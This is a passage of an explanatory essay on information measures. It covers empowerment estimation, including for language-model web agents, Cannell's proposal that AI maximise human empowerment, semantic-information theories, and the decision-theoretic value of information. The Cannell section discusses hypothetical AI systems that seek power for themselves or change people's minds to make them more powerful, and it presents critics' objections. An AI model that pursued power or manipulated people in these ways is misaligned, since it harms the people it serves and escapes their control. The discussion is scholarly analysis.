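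When outcomes are partly random, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It usually starts with all actions equally likely, shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the mutual information stops rising. For long horizons, another method keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to the mutual information and extends them.

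When movement is continuous, the designer has to assume some noise. Without it, an agent could in principle encode unlimited information in the exact angle of a joint and read it all back, so its empowerment would be infinite. One method estimates empowerment by sampling the outcomes of many actions, but it was too slow for robots to use as they moved. A faster method treats the effect of an action as approximately linear and the noise as Gaussian, which turns the task into a standard problem in communications engineering. It also needs a limit on how forceful the actions can be. The number of bits calculated for a real robot therefore depends partly on the designer's assumptions about noise and force.

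### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, extended the idea to agents that read and write text, such as one that browses the web by reading pages and clicking links. Developers normally test these agents on tasks that people have written, which is expensive and can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Song and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no tasks or scores, so they used effective empowerment, the mutual information between the action the agent actually takes and its state a random number of steps later. Because this measure involves no maximisation, it depends on how the agent behaves as well as on where it is.

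EELMA works from records of the agent's runs. An embedding model turns the text of each state and action into a list of numbers. Neural networks then learn to pick out the state that came later from a set that includes states from other runs. They do this once given only the current state, and once given the agent's action as well. If knowing the action makes the later state easier to pick out, the action had some influence on it. The estimate is the average difference between the networks' scores with and without the action.

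Song and colleagues first tried this on a text version of a grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Both were small enough to calculate effective empowerment by counting, and EELMA's estimates were close to the correct values. EELMA also remained accurate when they described the same position in different words. Counting then treats each wording as a new state, and its typical error was 0.30 bits in the grid world and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

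In these games, agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Agents told to reason in writing before acting had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment in the grid world, compared with 0.01 for agents without that instruction. Song and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. Effective empowerment and reward had correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and the administration pages of an online shop, but no clear relationship on the shop's customer pages. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Three models are also very few for judging a correlation.

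They also changed the administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. This suggests that developers could use the measure to notice when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every such event in advance. However, the true value can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid attempts were too low by at least 0.127 bits on average, which is a large error compared with the 0.365 bits for valid ones.

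An agent can also score low because it has only one fixed goal. If it always took the same best action towards that goal in a given state, its effective empowerment would be zero, since anyone who knew the state could predict the action. The measure can test ability here because the agents had many different goals.

The theoretical link between empowerment and reward similarly assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so that an agent that can reach more states can satisfy more goals. People's goals are not spread evenly. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, and that the measure leaves out indirect power, such as influence over what other people believe and do.

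### Is empowering people enough?

The agents discussed so far all seek control for themselves. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an AI could instead maximise people's empowerment, and that a safe AI would then need no detailed model of human values. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as money, knowledge and influence. If power helps with almost any long-term goal, an AI can serve people's goals by giving them power, without knowing what those goals are.

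Cannell claims that at least one of four statements must be true:

- In realistic environments, different goals do not converge on empowerment.
- Approximate empowerment is not a useful motivation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.
- An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- The difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

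Cannell rejects the first because convergence seems obvious and already has strong support, and adds that if convergence failed, that would be good news for safety in another way. Rejecting the first mostly rules out the second, because if so many plans involve gaining power, an agent should benefit from being able to estimate it. The third is hard to believe because a capable AGI will need a detailed model of the world, which includes both itself and people. That leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI would predict possible futures, locate itself in them and estimate its own empowerment. An altruistic AGI would do the same for people, using mostly the same machinery.

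The step to the fourth statement is weak, because all four could be false. An AGI's goal might have nothing to do with anyone's empowerment, and it might seek power only as a means to that goal. This objection doesn't affect a more modest claim, that anyone who could reliably build an AGI to maximise its own empowerment would need only a small further change to make it maximise someone else's. Researchers have already trained assistants in simple games to increase another player's options. But Cannell concedes that convergence also makes the two kinds of AGI hard to tell apart, since both would begin by gathering power for themselves.

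The formula also has problems. If empowerment measures influence on what an agent senses, a mirror provides a great deal of it, because every movement produces a different reflection. In a world of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would do the same. Cannell would measure influence on the state of the world instead. But the maximum would still include actions nobody could work out. For example, anyone could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right string of characters, so a naive calculation counts the money as already theirs. Cannell would therefore count only the futures that an agent with realistic limits could bring about.

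The more serious objection is that people don't want only power. A commenter on Cannell's post considered two explanations for why people want fun and status. People might want empowerment and learn that fun and status help them get it, or evolution might have given them a direct desire for fun and status because these tended to lead to empowerment. The commenter thought the second was right, since people and animals do things for fun long before they could know it makes them more powerful. If so, people want fun for its own sake, and an AI that aimed only to empower them would have a different goal from theirs.

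Most people would also want an evening with friends even if it brought them no useful contacts. The critic later imagined a system of automatic contracts that coordinated people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that pursued only empowerment might install this system and remove the feelings that were no longer needed.

Cannell largely accepted the evolutionary account but denied that it undermined the proposal. He argued that, over a long enough period, maximising people's empowerment now is the same as maximising their ability to get whatever they value later. This works for goals that people can put off. But another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that an AI with this objective would have people gather resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that it would favour saving, and suggested using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the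 long term.

The AI might also find it easier to change people than to help them. The first commenter compared an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them into being better at earning it. Both leave the person with more power on Tuesday. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the money itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient, but not wrong by the AI's own standard. Cannell also expects that human minds could eventually become the main limit on human empowerment, and that the AI would then want to change them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, though they might remove some human values.

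In a later exchange he proposed an AI that maximises people's empowerment as of a fixed date, regardless of what they do with it afterwards. The critic agreed that this would remove the AI's reason to stop people from eventually using up their power. Until that date, however, the AI would still treat every evening with friends as a loss unless it made someone more powerful. To avoid this, the AI would need to know what people enjoy and how much it matters to them, which is part of the knowledge of human values that the proposal was meant to do without.

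## The view that a quantity of information says nothing about meaning

Empowerment assigns the same 1 bit to a switch for a decorative lamp and a switch for the sprinklers. Many philosophers think such results are unavoidable because a number of bits can show how much information a signal carries but not what the information is. They conclude that no refinement of the number will make it a measure of meaning. *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann, 2023) collects statements of this view from Fred Dretske, Daniel Dennett and others. These philosophers wanted to bring back the meaning that Shannon had set aside, but they disagree about where to look for it.

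### Counting what a sentence excludes

Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked out the first detailed theory of semantic information in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). It starts from the idea that a sentence carries information by excluding ways the world might have been. Their example is a census of three people, A, B and C, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four kinds, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "A is male" excludes half of them.

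They defined two measures of how much a sentence $s$ excludes:

$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = \log_2\frac{1}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the sentence is true before anyone has looked. If all 64 results are equally probable, the measures come out as follows:

| Sentence | Results left open | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is male or not male | 64 | 0 | 0 bits |
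| A is male or young | 48 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| A is male | 32 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| A is male and young | 16 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| A full description of all three people | 1 | 63/64 | 6 bits |
| A is male and not male | 0 | 1 | infinite |

They needed two measures because people's intuitions about amounts of information conflict. The sentences "A is male" and "A is young" are independent, so it seems that each should add the same amount, and with inf each adds 1 bit. But the two sentences also overlap, since each implies that A is male or young. With cont, the overlap counts only once, so the second sentence adds 1/4 where the first added 1/2.

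The measure inf can also give two sentences more information together than the sum of what it gives each alone. Suppose there are 64 kinds of person. One clue narrows A down to 32 kinds, another clue also narrows A down to 32, and only one kind fits both clues. Each clue alone carries 1 bit, but together they identify A's kind exactly and carry 6 bits.

The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but its probabilities describe how strongly the evidence supports a sentence, starting from no evidence, rather than how often a source sends each signal. Making all 64 results equally probable is convenient, but it rules out learning from experience, because someone who found that A and B were both male would still put the chance that C is male at one half. For scientific use, Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore required that each observed case of a property make the next more probable.

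### Why a contradiction scores highest

A logical truth, such as "A is male or not male", holds whatever the census finds, so it excludes nothing and both measures give it zero. They also give zero to "17 × 19 = 323", although many people would have to work that out. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assumed an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and they granted that such a sentence could be highly informative for a real person in some other sense. Philosophers call the general problem the scandal of deduction, because the theory implies that nobody learns anything from a valid proof. Epiplexity avoids a similar result because it depends on the learner's computing power.

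A contradiction excludes all 64 results, so it has the highest possible cont, 1, and infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence excludes, and said they were not concerned with its truth or scientific value.

This answer is reasonable if cont and inf measure only the strength of a claim, but less satisfactory if they are supposed to measure what someone would gain by hearing the claim. A census report that contradicts itself doesn't help anyone find out who lives in the village.

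### Floridi's truth requirement

*Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed to remove the paradox by making truth part of the definition of semantic information. His *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005) defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. On this definition, false information is not a kind of information, just as a false policeman is not a kind of policeman.

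Floridi also replaced probability with a measure of how far a statement is from the actual situation. The discrepancy, $\vartheta$, runs from −1 to 1. It is zero for a statement that is completely accurate and precise, positive for a true statement that is vague, and negative for a false one. The informativeness of a statement is

$$\iota(s) = 1 - \vartheta(s)^2$$

For a vague truth, the discrepancy is the share of possible situations in which the statement would hold. "A is male" holds in 32 of the 64 situations, so if it is true, its discrepancy is 0.5 and its informativeness is 0.75. For a falsehood made up of several simple claims, the discrepancy is minus the share of those claims that are wrong. A full description of the three people with one mistake among its six claims has a discrepancy of −1/6 and an informativeness of 0.97. Floridi assigns logical truths a discrepancy of 1 and contradictions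 −1, so both have zero informativeness.

A false statement can therefore score higher than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200 people" is true, but the false statement is more informative. Floridi can accept this by separating being informative from being information, so that the false figure is more informative but only the true range is information. The caterer would still rather have the false figure, so the truth requirement doesn't pick out the more useful statement.

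The measure also has a technical problem. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, points out that the rule for falsehoods does not give contradictions a discrepancy of −1. In "A is male and A is not male", exactly one claim is wrong, so the rule gives −1/2 and an informativeness of 0.75, the same as for the truth "A is male". Floridi could reply that the rule covers only statements that might have been true and that he assigns contradictions their value separately, but then the measure gives the right answer for contradictions only because he stipulated it.

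The other half of Coghill's objection, which is harder to answer, is that a description that is wrong on all six claims has a discrepancy of −1, although Floridi reserves that value for contradictions. The description isn't contradictory, and anyone who knew that every claim was wrong could reverse them all to get a completely true description.

### Information that is false

Björn Lundgren (2019), in *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?*, argues that Floridi's definition, which requires information to be true, departs too far from how people use the word. When two witnesses contradict each other, people would ordinarily say that the jury has two pieces of information and must decide which is true. On Floridi's definition, the jury can't know which testimony is information until it has made that decision. Likewise, nobody could call a weather forecast information until the weather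 arrived, and Einstein would have shown that Newton's mechanics was never information.

Lundgren also rejects the comparison with a false policeman. A false alarm is still an alarm, since the correct answer to whether it went off is yes.

Lundgren also argues against the truth requirement using the sentence "This is not semantic information". Suppose it meets every condition for semantic information except possibly truth. If it is true, it meets them all and so is semantic information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails the truth condition and so isn't semantic information, which makes it true. Lundgren admits that this does not defeat the truth requirement outright. A defender might try to treat the sentence like the ordinary liar paradox, "this sentence is false", which causes trouble for theories of truth in general.

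Lundgren deals with contradictions by distinguishing being information from being informative. A contradiction can be information without informing anyone, so one can require truth for informing but not for information. Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, also reject the truth requirement, arguing that it is false if information is to help explain human cognition. People reason and act on false information much as they do on true information, so psychologists need a term that covers both.

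Fresco and Michael think the contradiction result looks paradoxical only if someone makes at least one of three mistakes: treating "information" and "informativeness" as synonyms, treating logic as a theory of how to reason, or thinking that a valid argument is enough for a rational inference. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. But a sensible person who notices a contradiction in their beliefs looks for the wrong belief instead of going on to believe everything.

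Both sides rely heavily on the distinction between information and informativeness. Bório de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi’s Semantic Information Revisited*, argues that the distinction is unstable in Floridi's theory and cannot explain what the theory needs it to explain. Lundgren distinguishes the two differently but would also need to explain how informativeness depends on truth, given that the caterer does better with the false figure. One option is to measure closeness to the truth, as several rival theories do. The false figure then scores well because it is off by only one guest.

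Much of this dispute is about which concept to call "information", and Lundgren accepts true information as a subcategory. For usefulness, the caterer's case matters more than the name, since a slightly false statement can be very useful and a true one nearly useless.

### What a signal indicates

Smoke and tree rings carry information, though nobody wrote them. Dretske's account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) covers such cases. On his account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1, because of a law of nature or something similar. Dretske chose this strict condition because he wanted information to be able to give people knowledge. He held that false information isn't a kind of information, just as decoy ducks and rubber ducks aren't kinds of duck.

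The strictness has odd consequences. Suppose the fire alarm always rings when there is a fire but also rings on one in a thousand days without one. A ring then makes the probability of fire about 0.91. These false alarms reduce the mutual information between alarm and fire only from 0.081 to 0.076 bits, but on Dretske's account the ring no longer carries the information that there is a fire. For the same reason, in a world where damp grass sometimes smoulders, smoke does not carry the information that there is a fire.

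The philosopher Ruth Millikan relaxed the condition by requiring a reliable connection only within a particular region of space and time. An animal can use smoke as a sign of fire if it stays in places where smoke is reliably connected to fire.

Dretske's condition also makes it hard to explain mistakes. If a thought about cats gets its content from what reliably causes it, and small dogs seen at dusk sometimes cause it too, it is unclear why the thought is about cats rather than cats-or-small-dogs. If it were about cats-or-small-dogs, a person who saw a dog and thought "cat" would not be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor's solution was that dogs cause the thought only because cats do, while cats would cause it even if dogs did not. He concluded that a thought's meaning is different from the information it carries.

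### What a signal is for

Teleosemantics, developed largely by Millikan, explains mistakes in terms of what a signal is for. It holds that content depends on a function that someone designed or that natural selection produced. In the basic case, as Mann describes it, a sender and a receiver have the function of bringing about some result together. The receiver's success depends on a state of the world that it can't observe directly, so it uses the sender's signal as a guide. The signal's truth condition is the state that has to hold for the receiver's response to succeed.

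The alarm fits this model well. A designer built the sensor and bell to get people out of a burning building. Leaving achieves that purpose only if there is a fire, so a ring means there is a fire. When burnt toast sets off the alarm, the ring is false. Dretske's account implies that this ring carries no information about fire, but under teleosemantics it can still mean there is a fire and be wrong.

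Mann uses the same account to argue that communication engineers have never ignored content altogether. Suppose an engineer sends the results of coin tosses, using 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The signal 101 represents heads, tails, heads, and the receiver has to know that relation to reconstruct the results. Morse code uses a single dot for E because E is the most common letter in English. To design such a code, an engineer has to decide what each signal stands for. Mann reads Shannon as setting aside the meaning of the messages at the source, but not the relation between signals and those messages.

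Mann's argument corrects a common exaggeration, but it gives a signal very little content. The signal represents only a string of letters, whether the string is a warning or gibberish. Mann also accepts that mutual information alone is not enough to distinguish a signal from any other correlation. That requires the rest of the model, including its sender, receiver and purpose.

### Isaac's case for content in Shannon's theory

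In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2017) goes further and argues that standard information theory already contains an account of content. The idea comes partly from Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Turing needed to know which settings of the Enigma machine an intercepted message supported, and by how much. His measure compares the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence with its probability before.

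Isaac makes this comparison for every event that a signal might bear on and keeps the results in a list, or vector:

$$v(e) = \left\langle \log_2\frac{P(e_1|e)}{P(e_1)},\; \log_2\frac{P(e_2|e)}{P(e_2)},\; \ldots \right\rangle$$

Each entry shows how much the signal $e$ raises or lowers the probability of one event. For smoke, the entries for fire, danger and low visibility are large and positive, while the entry for a thunderstorm may be negative. Isaac claims that this list is what smoke means, in the same sense that dark clouds mean rain.

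The door plate shows how a list can distinguish messages that provide the same number of bits. Before anyone reads the plate, all 256 codes are equally probable, so a plate reading 00000001 and a plate reading 11111110 would each provide 8 bits. Their lists differ because one raises the probability that 00000001 opens the door and the other raises the probability that 11111110 does. Information gain is the average of the entries for the competing possibilities, weighted by their new probabilities. Isaac writes that this averaging "erases the particular content".

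Isaac cites work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy as evidence that the lists capture something about meaning. Bullinaria and Levy represented each word by how much its presence changed the probability of finding other words nearby, then tested the results on tasks such as answering synonym questions from an English-language exam. Lists like Isaac's did worst of all the kinds they tried, and the same lists with every negative entry replaced by zero did best.

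Isaac blames the failure on limited data. In a small collection of text, two words may fail to appear together by chance, which produces large negative entries that mean nothing. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that the corrected lists had an even bigger lead on a smaller collection. But the winning version leaves out everything a word makes less probable, so it supports a variant of Isaac's account more than the account itself. Bullinaria and Levy claimed to capture only some aspects of word meaning. The lists show how words are related to one another, which helps with synonyms but doesn't connect the word "fire" to actual fires.

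Isaac's account handles error differently from teleosemantics. Smoke from damp grass still raises the probability of fire, because smoke and fire generally go together, so it is not a false sign even when nothing is burning. Isaac suggests that a signal could be wrong if the probabilities had changed, for example if fires had become rare but people still interpreted smoke in the old way, and leaves the details to future work. But a person who ran from a building because burnt toast set off the alarm would probably say that the alarm was wrong that day, whether or not alarms had become less reliable.

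The account also gives content to every event that is correlated with anything. Isaac considers this a strength, because the correlations exist whether or not anyone uses them. Some events become signs, and others worth knowing about, only when organisms detect the signs and respond to the other events according to their importance for survival.

Isaac therefore has a good answer to the claim that information theory leaves out content, because the probabilities used to calculate Shannon's quantities show which events a signal bears on. But this supports the older view about the quantities themselves, since averaging over events to get a single number removes that content. A learning agent rewarded for information gain receives only that number.

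### The three devices again

The accounts disagree about the random display, the door code and the fire alarm:

| Account | Random pattern | Door code | Ringing alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap and Bar-Hillel | 8 bits | 8 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Floridi | Fully informative about the display | Fully informative about the code | Fully informative about whether there is a fire |
| Dretske | Information about the display only | Information about the lock, if plate and lock always match | Information that there is a fire, if the alarm never errs |
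| Teleosemantics | No content if nobody uses it as a signal | The code for the lock, if someone put up the plate for visitors | There is a fire, even if the alarm is wrong |
| Isaac | Changes probabilities only for the display | Changes probabilities for the lock | Changes probabilities for fire, danger and much else |

For Carnap and Bar-Hillel, the figures apply to sentences that report what each device shows or indicates. The sentence giving today's random pattern is about the display and excludes 255 of 256 possibilities, so it ranks above "there is a fire". Floridi's measure gives all complete and accurate answers the same rank, whatever the question. He later developed a separate theory of relevance, which suggests that truth and precision weren't enough.

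Dretske's and Isaac's accounts separate the display from the other devices because the display's pattern indicates nothing beyond itself. Both accounts identify what information is about but not whether it matters, so neither ranks the alarm above the door code or above a light that shows whether a decorative lamp is on.

Teleosemantics comes closer because it holds that a signal has content only if something has the function of using it. But the light for the lamp also has a function, and its content is as genuine as the alarm's. An alarm in an empty building also keeps its meaning, because its designer built it to warn people of fires.

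## The view that information is useful only relative to a decision

Decision theorists and economists measure a signal's value by how much it adds to the payoff someone can expect from a particular decision. By this measure, an alarm in an empty building is worth nothing, because nobody is there to act on it. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the measure in 1966. He thought that no theory built on probabilities alone could show how much an uncertainty matters to the person who faces it.

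The value of information is the expected gain in a given decision from having a signal before choosing. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes it as a difference between two expected payoffs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\,|\,s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here $u(a,\theta)$ is the payoff from action $a$ when the state of the world is $\theta$. The left term is the expected payoff from choosing the best action after seeing the signal $s$, and the right term is the best expected payoff without seeing it.

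### What the fire alarm is worth

Suppose evacuating an office costs $200 in lost work, and a fire with people inside costs $10,000. The chance of fire on any day is 0.01, as before. Without an alarm, staying in costs $100 a day on average and evacuating every day costs $200, so people stay. With a perfect alarm, they leave only on the 1% of days when it rings, which costs $2 a day on average. The alarm is therefore worth $98 a day in an occupied building and nothing in an empty one.

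If a fire would cost $1 million, the alarm is worth $198 a day. A costlier fire would not make the alarm worth more, because without it the firm would keep people out every day for $200.

Real alarms can ring without a fire or miss one, and these errors have very different costs. An alarm that also rings on one in a thousand days without a fire carries 0.076 bits and, at the original costs, is worth $97.80. An alarm that misses one fire in ten carries 0.069 bits and is worth $88.20. Compared with a perfect alarm, the misses lose a little over twice as many bits as the false alarms, but about fifty times as much money. Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, makes the same point about cancer tests and earthquake forecasts, where missing a rare event often does more harm than a false report.

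At the original costs, people should leave when the chance of fire is above 2%. A weather report that puts the chance at 0.5% on damp days and 1.5% on dry ones would change their beliefs but not their behaviour, so it would be worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general rule: a signal has positive value exactly when it has some chance of making a previously best action no longer best. Someone undecided between two actions can therefore gain from very weak evidence, and the gain is roughly proportional to how far the evidence moves their beliefs, provided it helps break the tie. For someone who can adjust an action smoothly, such as how much to invest, the gain grows with the square of that distance, so weak evidence is worth very little.

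### When one signal is better for everyone

One of Liang's exercises works like a second medical opinion. A patient is equally likely to have either of two illnesses, and a doctor identifies the right one three times in four. A second doctor is just as reliable and judges independently. If the doctors agree, the patient follows their shared advice. If they disagree, the two illnesses are again equally likely, so the patient might as well follow the first doctor. The second opinion raises the information about the illness from 0.19 to 0.33 bits, but the chance of getting the right treatment stays at 0.75.

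The second opinion becomes valuable if the patient also has a cautious treatment that works 80% of the time for either illness. With one opinion, the cautious treatment is the best choice. With two, the patient can reserve it for cases where the doctors disagree, which raises the chance of success to 86%.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as good as another in every decision. His condition is that the other signal is a garbled copy, meaning that someone could produce it from the better signal by adding noise or throwing part of it away, without looking at the state itself. One opinion is a garbled copy of two, since anyone who has heard both can forget the second. If the illnesses are A and B, the chances of each pair of opinions are:

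| What the patient hears | If the illness is A | If the illness is B |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors say A | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| First says A, second says B | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| First says B, second says A | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Both doctors say B | 1/16 | 9/16 |

Forgetting the second opinion merges the top two rows into one and the bottom two into another. The patient then has a 12 in 16 chance of hearing the right illness, the same as if they had seen only the first doctor.

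The easy half of Blackwell's theorem is that if one signal is a garbled copy of another, someone with the original can do at least as well in any decision. They can garble their own signal and then do whatever a person with the copy would do. The other half is that if a signal is not a garbled copy of another, there is some decision in which it does better than the other. To prove this, Liang considers every pattern of behaviour that the other signal allows, where a pattern gives the chance of each action in each state. These patterns form a convex set. The signal that is not a garbled copy must allow some pattern outside the set, and a flat surface can separate that pattern from the set. The coefficients of the surface, read as payoffs, give a decision in which that signal does better.

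Mutual information respects Blackwell's order, since garbling a signal never adds bits. But the order leaves many pairs of signals unranked, because each signal is better for some decision-maker. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, study a less demanding order introduced by the statistician Erich Lehmann. It considers only decisions where higher actions suit higher states, as when a bidder in an auction should offer more for a more valuable object. Lehmann's order therefore ranks more pairs, and Cheng and Kim prove that mutual information respects it too.

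### More bits, less value

Suppose a state is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the state is 1. With no signal, the agent should say it isn't, which gives an expected reward of 0.75.

A halving signal carries 1 bit and shows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If the state is 3 or 4, the agent would have been right without the signal. If it is 1 or 2, the agent has even odds and can do no better than before, so the expected payoff stays at 0.75. A spotting signal carries only 0.81 bits and shows only whether the state is 1, but it raises the expected payoff to 1.

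The result turns round for an agent that has to say whether the state is 1 or 2:

| Question | No signal | Halving signal (1 bit) | Spotting signal (0.81 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the state 1? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Is the state 1 or 2? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

So neither signal is a garbled copy of the other. Lehmann's order can't rank them either, because both questions belong to the class of decisions it covers. Any single number that ranks one signal above the other will be wrong for one of these agents. An agent rewarded for information gain about the state would choose the halving signal no matter which question it later had to answer.

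Information gain has an advantage, though, when learning takes several steps. Suppose a parity signal shows whether the state is odd or even. Neither this signal nor the halving signal alone raises the payoff for answering "Is the state 1?", but together they identify the state and raise the payoff from 0.75 to 1. An agent that judged each signal only by its immediate value would have no reason to collect either, while an agent rewarded for information gain would collect both. A decision-based agent can avoid this mistake by valuing whole sequences of observations, but this takes much more computation. Information gain can therefore be a good guide to what is worth learning on the way to a goal, even when it is a poor measure of the final benefit.

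### When bits do measure value

Defenders of mutual information can reply more strongly that in some decisions, the value of a signal is exactly the number of bits it provides. One is forecasting under a logarithmic score. The forecaster gives a probability to every state and receives a score of $\log_2 q(\theta)$, where $q(\theta)$ is the probability given to the true state. The best policy is to report one's honest beliefs, which gives an expected score of minus their entropy. A signal improves this score by the average amount it reduces entropy, which is the mutual information. *Private Private Information* (2021) also treats mutual information as the expected utility from one particular decision problem.

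Betting is another case. John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's, showed in 1956 that a gambler who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible over many rounds should divide it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A signal then raises the growth rate, measured in doublings per round, by exactly the mutual information between the signal and the outcome.

Suppose a bookmaker pays four times the stake on whichever of the four states comes up. Without a signal, a gambler puts a quarter of their wealth on each state and always gets it all back. With the halving signal, they put half on each of the two remaining states, so their wealth doubles every round. With the spotting signal, their wealth quadruples when the state is 1 and otherwise grows by a third, which averages 0.81 doublings a round. After ten rounds, the halving signal has turned $1 into $1,024, and the spotting signal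 has typically turned it into about $277. The signal with more bits is better for this gambler.

Lu objects that equating the gain from betting with mutual information ignores the odds and the money a gambler holds back. In Lu's example, a gambler can bet only on heads, winning twice the stake or losing it. The best bet on a fair coin is a quarter of one's wealth, which gives 0.08 doublings a round. A gambler who knew each result in advance would bet everything when heads was coming and nothing otherwise, for 0.79 doublings. Knowing the result thus adds 0.71 doublings, although the signal carries one bit. If the gambler could also bet on tails at the same odds, knowing the result would add exactly one doubling. Lu's objection shows that Kelly's result depends on which bets are available, but doesn't refute it.

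*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) covers a wider class of cases, in which investors fear ruin and no investment offers a guaranteed profit. The paper ranks signal A above signal B if, whenever an investor would buy B at some price, they would also buy A at that price. For an investor with given prior beliefs, this ranks every pair of signals, and the ranking matches how much each signal reduces the entropy of those beliefs, whatever the investor's wealth or taste for risk. The paper also shows that no similar ranking holds for all prior beliefs, so two investors with different priors can rank the same signals differently.

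Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, finds an exact price under narrower assumptions. If payoffs and signals follow bell curves, and investors' dislike of risk doesn't change with their wealth, then a signal is worth its mutual information divided by their risk aversion. Rice also shows that a data seller can exploit this by adding useless data series, which always raises the expected estimate of mutual information from a finite sample, and with it the estimated value. In one check on US share returns, Rice shifted the dates of two groups of industries so that they no longer matched. The usual estimate of mutual information between the groups was still 0.065 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a correction brought it down to almost zero.

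In forecasting and betting, bits measure value because every difference between outcomes has money on it. A gambler profits as much from telling 3 from 4 as from telling 1 from 2. Someone in a burning building has nothing at stake in the pattern of a random display, so the 8 bits it provides are worth nothing to them.

### Measures with a goal inside

Some recent theories keep Shannon's mathematics but build the goal into it. Lu starts with a truth function, $T(\theta_j|x)$, which gives how true a statement is when the actual state is $x$, from 0 to 1. For a goal, the same function gives how well an outcome meets it. Lu's examples include trains arriving within a minute of the timetable and electric cars travelling more than 500 km. The information in an action $a_j$ aimed at the goal is then

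$$I(X;a_j/\theta_j) = \sum_i P(x_i|a_j)\,\log_2\frac{T(\theta_j|x_i)}{T(\theta_j)}$$

Here $P(x_i|a_j)$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ after action $a_j$, and $T(\theta_j)$ is how well the goal would be met on average without the action. If the goal would be met a quarter of the time without the action and always with it, the action scores 2 bits.

This measure depends on what the agent wants but not on how much the agent wants it. Suppose the goal is a day without a fire, which would happen 99% of the time anyway. An action that guarantees it scores 0.014 bits. If the goal is instead to have a decorative lamp on, which would happen half the time anyway, an action that guarantees it scores 1 bit. Lu treats the value of information as a separate quantity, the increase in the growth rate of an investor's money. It can be negative, because an investor who trusts a wrong prediction may lose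 money by acting on it. The standard value of information is never negative, because it assumes people interpret signals correctly and can ignore them.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, Niu and Zhang (2026) instead group all messages that lead to the same best action. The entropy of the groups, which they call pragmatic entropy, measures uncertainty about what to do. Their example is a self-driving car at a traffic light that is green 60% of the time, yellow 30% and red 10%. The colour has 1.295 bits of entropy. They group green and yellow as "go", which leaves 0.469 bits, and conclude that the car doesn't need to tell green from yellow.

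Their own payoffs contradict this:

| Light | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Green | +10 | −5 |
| Yellow | −2 | +1 |
| Red | −100 | +5 |

The car should stop at yellow. Grouping yellow with green discards information the decision needs, even though the grouping looks sensible, and gives an expected payoff of 5.9, compared with 6.8 for a car that sees all three colours. Grouping yellow with red keeps the payoff at 6.8 and leaves 0.971 bits. This correction follows from Niu and Zhang's theory, under which any group whose members call for different actions should be split.

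Even with the right groups, pragmatic entropy depends only on how often each action is best, so it would stay the same if the penalty for running a red light were 100 times as large. Niu and Zhang therefore add a value of information, measured in payoffs, and weigh it against the cost of sending the message. They acknowledge that the theory needs an explicit utility function, and they leave to future work cases where people's goals are unclear or changing.

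### An agent that has no goal yet

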